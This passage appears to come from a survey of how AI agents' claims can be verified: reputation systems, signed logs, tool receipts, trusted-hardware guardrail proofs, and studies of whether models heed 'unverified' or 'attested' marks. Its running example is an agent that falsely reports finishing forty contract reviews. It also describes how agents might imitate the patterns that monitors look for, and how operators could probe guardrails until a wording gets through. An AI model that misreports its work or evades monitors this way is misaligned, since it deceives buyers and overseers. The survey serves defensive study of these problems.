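The replies work better together. The manufacturer could require a named operator, a deposit, and signed results for contract reviews done by the agent's current version. These would satisfy most of the eight preconditions at least partly. The largest remaining gap is observable behaviour, since someone still has to check whether the agent did the work.

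### Watching agents instead of rating them

Hu and colleagues would focus on that gap. They want software that compares an agent's actions with its declared limits as it works, and restricts or stops the agent as soon as it exceeds them. This would protect a buyer even if the agent had no memory, did not fear punishment and ran on a different model from the day before. They admit that agents may learn to imitate the patterns such software looks for, and that nobody has yet studied how the parts of their design would work together.

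Monitoring also takes a lot of resources, and it may expose a client's confidential documents to the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore use reputation to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. New agents would work under spending limits and mandatory supervision, and agents with good records would have more freedom. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents.

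The two approaches can be combined. The manufacturer could check the file log on each of the contract agent's first ten jobs, then on a random selection of later ones, much as BOINC's server did with volunteers' machines. If a log showed that the agent had opened thirty-one files instead of forty, the manufacturer could stop the job and publish the result. Very few of the 155,000 ratings in the study came with such evidence.

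## Claimed and attested labels among language-model agents

Bouts, a website where AI agents compete at programming challenges, puts one of two badges on every item in an agent's public profile. According to Bouts' *Verified Reputation*, "platform-verified" items come from the site's own contest records, and "self-reported" items come from the agent's owner. The ERC-8004 registries, by contrast, don't mark which ratings somebody has checked.

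| Platform-verified | Self-reported |
|---|---|
| number of challenges entered and completed | description and website |
| average score in each category, such as debugging | skills and industries |
| monthly average scores for the last six months | model name, supporting software and version |
| consistency score | availability |

Bouts sets the challenges and judges the entries, so it is much like BOINC's server, which granted credit only for jobs it had set itself. Bouts also publishes how many challenges an agent entered and how many it completed, so an owner can't hide abandoned attempts. Everything in the left-hand column records past conduct, so the label depends on a small reputation system, though one that accepts no outside reports.

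Even so, the badges can suggest more than Bouts has checked. The site hides an agent's statistics until the agent has completed three public challenges, because one good score reveals little about reliability. It then awards a "Verified Competitor" badge, even if the agent did badly in all three. The consistency score measures how much an agent's results vary, so a consistently mediocre agent could score well on it.

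The model's name is self-reported. An owner could enter contests with an expensive model, switch to a cheap one and keep the verified results. Bouts' page on agent discovery describes a possible later step, in which the site would test the skills owners list and give its badge to those that pass.

### What can stand behind "attested"

Suppose the contract agent's closing line, "all forty contracts reviewed", had the word "attested" beside it. Four kinds of evidence could justify the word:

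| Evidence | In the contract job | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| signed record | the server that holds the contracts signs a note each time the agent opens one | an agent that opens a file and ignores it |
| repeated work | somebody reviews a few of the contracts again | mistakes in the other contracts |
| outside evaluator | a testing firm scores the agent on similar contracts | a change in the agent since the test |
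| hardware | a protected processor signs a statement of which program ran | a program that does the job badly |

Repeating part of the work is the simplest of these checks. If the manufacturer picks five of the forty contracts at random, the sample has a 74% chance of including at least one of the nine the agent never opened. With ten, the chance is about 95%. The check succeeds only if the summary of an unopened contract is visibly wrong or missing, which seems likely but isn't certain.

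Some claims can be checked with less work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checks whether the code has changed when an agent says it has fixed a bug. Unchanged code refutes the claim, but a change shows only that the claim could be true, so someone still has to run the tests.

### Signed records and who writes them

Most agents already produce a log that could be signed to attest to their work, but the log is usually the operator's own account. A program called a harness runs the model, carries out its tool calls and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote to the log in every one.

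Dai and colleagues also tested a common protection called a hash chain. Each entry in the log includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone can detect a later change. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed inspection all 28 times, because the entries were false from the start and nobody had changed them since.

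Logs can be wrong without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For one company's model, 19 of 28 logs were missing tool calls the model had made, mostly or entirely because of such rejections.

Careful reading was a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and asked models and people to spot the altered copies. One of the better models flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the originals. By majority vote, groups of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Comparing each log with a second one that the researchers kept outside the harness worked far better. On one set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

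*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why auditors need a record written by something other than the agent. One unapproved email refutes the claim that "a person approves every external email", but confirming the claim requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email. The agent's own log can't provide that assurance because an entry may be missing. In Zhao's invented example, a signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway shows four.

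The manufacturer can be its own second writer if it keeps the contracts on its own server and has the server record every file the agent fetches. A log with thirty-one entries would show that the agent's closing line was false. This check needs no new standard, and it probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any in the example.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each outside service an agent uses sign a receipt for every call it receives. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because neither holds the signing key. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, that an agent that never makes a call leaves no receipt, and that services currently have little reason to join. Missing receipts are less of a problem when an agent claims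 to have finished a job, because the buyer knows how many to expect.

wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes a small trial of signed responses. In it, 78 agents tried to find and use a formatting tool on a website, which signed each successful response along with the time. A success counted only if the signature was valid, the time fell within that round, and no other agent had used the same signature. The trial confirmed 53 successes. One of them came with a log listing a single request, although the job needed at least two. The signature showed that the agent had succeeded and that its log was wrong.

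Signatures did not help verify reports of failure, because a service cannot issue a receipt for a call it never received. When the site moved the tool to an unusual address, five of eight agents reported that the tool didn't exist.

Receipts from the operator's own software can still catch honest mistakes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which that software signs a receipt for each tool call and compares it with the agent's text. If the agent claims five search results and the receipt shows three, the claim fails the check. A dishonest operator could get around this because it controls the signing software.

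### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's messages and actions and blocks those that break its rules. An operator can advertise a guardrail without running it, and customers who use the agent over the internet have no way to tell. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use a trusted execution environment to turn this self-reported claim into an attested one. The operator's instructions to the agent stay private. The method works as follows:

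1. The operator builds the guardrail into a wrapper, a published program that handles all the agent's messages.
2. The trusted execution environment loads the wrapper and computes a fingerprint of its code.
3. The operator loads the private agent into the wrapper. The fingerprint doesn't cover the agent.
4. A user sends a message, the agent replies, and the guardrail screens the exchange.
5. The environment signs a statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the message and reply.
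6. The user confirms that the signature leads back to the hardware platform, that the first fingerprint matches the published code, and that the second matches the conversation.

Jin, Duan and colleagues built this on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When they tried to cheat, the user's checks caught all 10 attempts with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered statement and all 100 with an altered reply.

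They measured the delay with a safety filter on chat messages and with a fact checker on factual questions. Adding up the guardrail, the reply and the signing gives these average times:

| Test | Ordinary server | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| chat messages, safety filter | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| factual questions, fact checker | 17.9 seconds | 22.9 seconds |

The average slowdown was 34%. Signing took only about a tenth of a second, and most of the rest came from encryption and from passing data in and out of the protected area. The user's check took 5 milliseconds.

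The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the wrapper and everything it needs must fit in protected memory. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $8, before any fees for the language model. A business that reviews contracts could easily afford the difference, but it might put off somebody who runs a free chatbot.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can still make mistakes. In the same study, the safety filter caught 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. The fact checker caught 81% of false statements. A dishonest operator can also study the published guardrail and try different wordings until one gets through. If the private agent can run its own commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

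In these experiments, the agent's model and the safety filter's model both ran on other companies' servers. The signed statement shows that the wrapper was built to contact those servers, but it can't show what ran on them. Jin, Duan and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these companies, and they warn operators not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

The same design might work better for the contract job than for safety. A wrapper could count the files the agent opens and attach the number to the summary. Counting files is much simpler than recognising unsafe advice, so a dishonest operator would have fewer errors to exploit.

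### Who checks the attester

A buyer that relies on a label must trust whoever issued it. Mittal proposes reducing this need for trust by having attesters publish tests that others can repeat. A certificate would identify a public benchmark, include the full transcript and give the random seed, a number that lets others reproduce the test's random choices. Anyone could then rerun the test, so an attester that invented results would risk exposure.

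Public logs would make such checks easier. One such log, Certificate Transparency, already records the certificates that authorities issue to websites, so that a domain's owner can find any it never requested. Mittal wants a similar log for agents' test results. It would be even more useful if it included failures. If a test wrongly passes a poor agent 10% of the time, an operator that can take it five times without disclosing the failures has a 41% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

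Attesters could also put down a deposit, which would go to the buyer if a repeat test showed that they had inflated a score. Buyers could keep their own record of each attester, as TRAVOS does for witnesses, and discount those whose scores proved too high.

Mittal concedes that an attester and an operator can profit from collusion until enough bad results accumulate. A log also can't show that an attester chose unusually easy questions, and some skills have no test that others can repeat with few resources.

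Requiring several attesters makes collusion harder. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count how many signers an attacker must corrupt to get a false claim accepted. The number is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three. This assumes that the signers are independent, and three testing firms with the same owner may in effect be a single signer.

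*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the key that signs a hardware attestation comes from a secret inside the machine, so the buyer is trusting the company that made the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that recent designs have given up resistance to physical attack for speed. The buyer must therefore also trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from its machines. An operator that keeps the machine in its own office offers weaker assurance, even with the same processor.

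### What a label is worth in numbers

Suppose 1,000 contract agents each claim to meet some standard, and 70% of the claims are true. An attester's test passes 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The value of the label, and of its absence, depends on who takes the test:

| Who takes the test | Labelled claims (true / false) | Chance a labelled claim is true | Unlabelled claims (true / false) | Chance an unlabelled claim is true |
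|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 665 / 30 | 0.96 | 35 / 270 | 0.11 |
| a random fifth | 133 / 6 | 0.96 | 567 / 294 | 0.66 |
| all agents with false claims and a tenth of the others | 67 / 30 | 0.69 | 633 / 270 | 0.70 |

A missing label is a strong warning when everyone takes the test, but it means very little when only a random fifth do, because a buyer with no labels to look at would already put the chance at 0.70. The economists' argument about silence therefore holds only if nearly all good sellers take part.

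In the bottom row, adverse selection, the problem Edelman found with TRUSTe's seal, makes the label worthless, even though the test is fairly good and as accurate as before. The result also depends on the share of claims that are true to begin with. If only 20% were true and everyone took the test, a labelled claim would be true 70% of the time.

By the beta formula, an agent that has no label but has done 18 of its last 20 jobs well has a 19/22 chance, or 0.86, of doing its next job well. The label's 0.96 is the chance that an agent meets the standard, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If agents that meet the standard succeed on 90% of jobs and those that fall short succeed on half, a labelled agent has about a 0.88 chance of doing its next job well, nearly the same as the unlabelled agent.

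When an agent's model changes, its job record and its ability label both go out of date, even if the attester never withdraws the label. The buyer's estimate for the agent with the 20-job record falls back to 0.5 if the old jobs provide no evidence about the new model. The label may be faster to replace, since a testing firm might examine the new version in an afternoon, while the agent would need 20 more jobs to rebuild its record.

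Even an agent's operator may not know that the underlying model has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to language models. Some services sold under one model's name gave responses whose fingerprints matched a different model.

### Whether language models heed the mark

These figures are useful only if the buyer gives the label its proper weight, and it is far from certain that a language model will.

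Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave models a question, the evidence needed to answer it and another agent's answer. After reading the other agent's message, models got 11% of the questions they could answer correctly on their own wrong. In 77 of 82 such cases that the researchers examined, the model had copied the other agent's mistake. Describing the message as an "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference on the question set large enough for a clear test. For two of the three models tested, the researchers ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points.

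Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested a similar mark on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which had to give an item's colour code or decline to answer. When a stored record contained a false code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials without the mark and in 15 of 24 when a field marked the record "unchecked". The mark did make the model more cautious with accurate records. It gave the correct code from 11 of 12 accurate records without the mark and from 3 of 12 with it.

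Bronder's samples are small, and the marked version differed from the unmarked one in several other ways. When Bronder repeated the test four days later, the false code's success rate without the mark fell to 7 in 24. The experiment therefore can't measure the effect of the word "unchecked" precisely, but the results show no sign that the mark protected the model.

Zhu and colleagues studied the opposite kind of mark, one that vouches for the source. Models had to decide whether to request a protected action, such as a payment, after reading a claim about its approval. These are the rates when the claim was false:

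| Model | No signature | Sender's identity verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The models could not tell true claims from false ones, so the experiment measured only how much they relied on the mark. Two models did not react at all. Nemotron became less willing to act when somebody had verified the sender, and also when the claim was true. Llama did respond to one warning, requesting the action much less often when the proof was out of date or covered something else.

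Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found a similar split among models that approve other agents' actions, only some of which heed an "unverified" mark. Hu also found that summaries often drop the mark. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) addresses this loss by storing a claim's status and source separately from its wording, which helped preserve them as agents passed the claim along.

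Studies of ordinary language suggest that models discount hearsay a little. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information either as something "you learned" or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording moved the model's probability estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less than the first. The new information typically moved estimates by 16 to 29 points, so hearsay kept most of its influence.

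Repetition can lead models to accept a claim from a doubtful source. Jhang cites *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) as showing that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, until the less credible source repeats its claim several times. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two models accepted far more lies when three outlets reported them instead of one, and ignored a note that all the reports were copies of one story, though Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note. A purchasing agent that behaved like the first two models would be an easy target for a Sybil attack, even if the registry labelled the duplicate reviews.

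### Fluent wording and forged credentials

The text around a label can also affect how much a model relies on a source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The models largely ignored a source that disagreed with the rest without giving reasons, but moved their estimates strongly towards its figure when it described a plausible method.

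Valid statistics strengthened this pull, but impossible ones had about 74% as much effect. One source gave a margin of error 50 to 60 times too small for its sample. The models nearly always spotted the error when they examined the claim alone, yet still gave the claim weight in the group chat. Telling them to verify the statistics made some of them more suspicious of both valid and false ones.

Claims about a tool can sway a model's choice, and contract agents could exploit this by listing "97.3% accuracy across 2,400 clauses" on their cards. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models choosing among tools gave checkable specifications no more weight than praise. With several lines of praise added, one model chose a tool that couldn't do the job 51% of the time, up from 16%. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), a single sentence calling a tool the most effective made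 two models use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool.

A seller can also invent a credential. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI agents search, negotiate and pay, dishonest sellers claimed honours such as "Michelin Guide featured" (InfoQ, 2025). According to DIGIT, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation, while GPT-4o and two smaller models were very vulnerable and sent payments to malicious sellers. This is weak evidence about forged credentials because the attacks also included hidden instructions, which may have caused most of the harm. The models are also more than a year old.

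### Leaving the check to ordinary software

Anyone can type "attested" on a card. A signature prevents forgery only if something verifies it, and a language model doesn't verify a signature by reading about it. Zhu and colleagues gave two models invalid proofs of authorisation, and one model still asked to go ahead in 52% of trials and the other in 54%. A simple program that checked the proofs blocked all these requests, but it accepted a false claim when corrupted signers had produced a valid proof.

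Models may also do better when they can check a claim than when they have to weigh a warning. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that looked up the correct colour code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never repeated any of the 96 false codes.

The manufacturer could combine these methods. Before the purchasing agent's model read any cards, ordinary software would verify the signatures and remove agents without an acceptable one, much as PolicyMaker would have. Praise and invented awards could then influence only the choice among the remaining agents.

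### The best case for each

Labels are most useful between parties that have never dealt with each other. In November 2026, a British research centre announced a £2.4 million grant to work on how such parties can check each other's claims. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier's agent that tells a new customer, a manufacturer, that the supplier's parts meet its specification and that the supplier is financially sound. The supplier won't open its confidential records, but the centre hopes cryptographic proofs will let the manufacturer check the claims without seeing them.

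If attested labels work, an honest newcomer could win a contract on its first day, without the initial period of poor treatment that Friedman and Resnick thought unavoidable when anyone can easily create a new name. Fake identities would gain nothing by praising one another, because each would have to pass the check. The system also would not depend on customers to complain. Checking a signature takes very little computation, however much the original test required.

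Reputation covers conduct that no attester can vouch for in advance. The contract agent's operator may promise to delete client files after a year or to refund a botched review. Nobody can yet test whether it will keep those promises, but past customers may know how it has behaved. Their reports can also lose the operator future work, which gives it a reason to remedy its failures even after the manufacturer has paid.

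Some bad service would pass every check on the work itself. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. Preventing sellers from charging for work they hadn't done brought little benefit, since they could still sell the wrong service. Reputation helped slightly. Similarly, an operator could sell the manufacturer a review of forty contracts when it needed only three reviewed. An attester could truthfully confirm that the agent had read all forty, but the manufacturer would have to learn from earlier customers that this operator always recommends the largest job.
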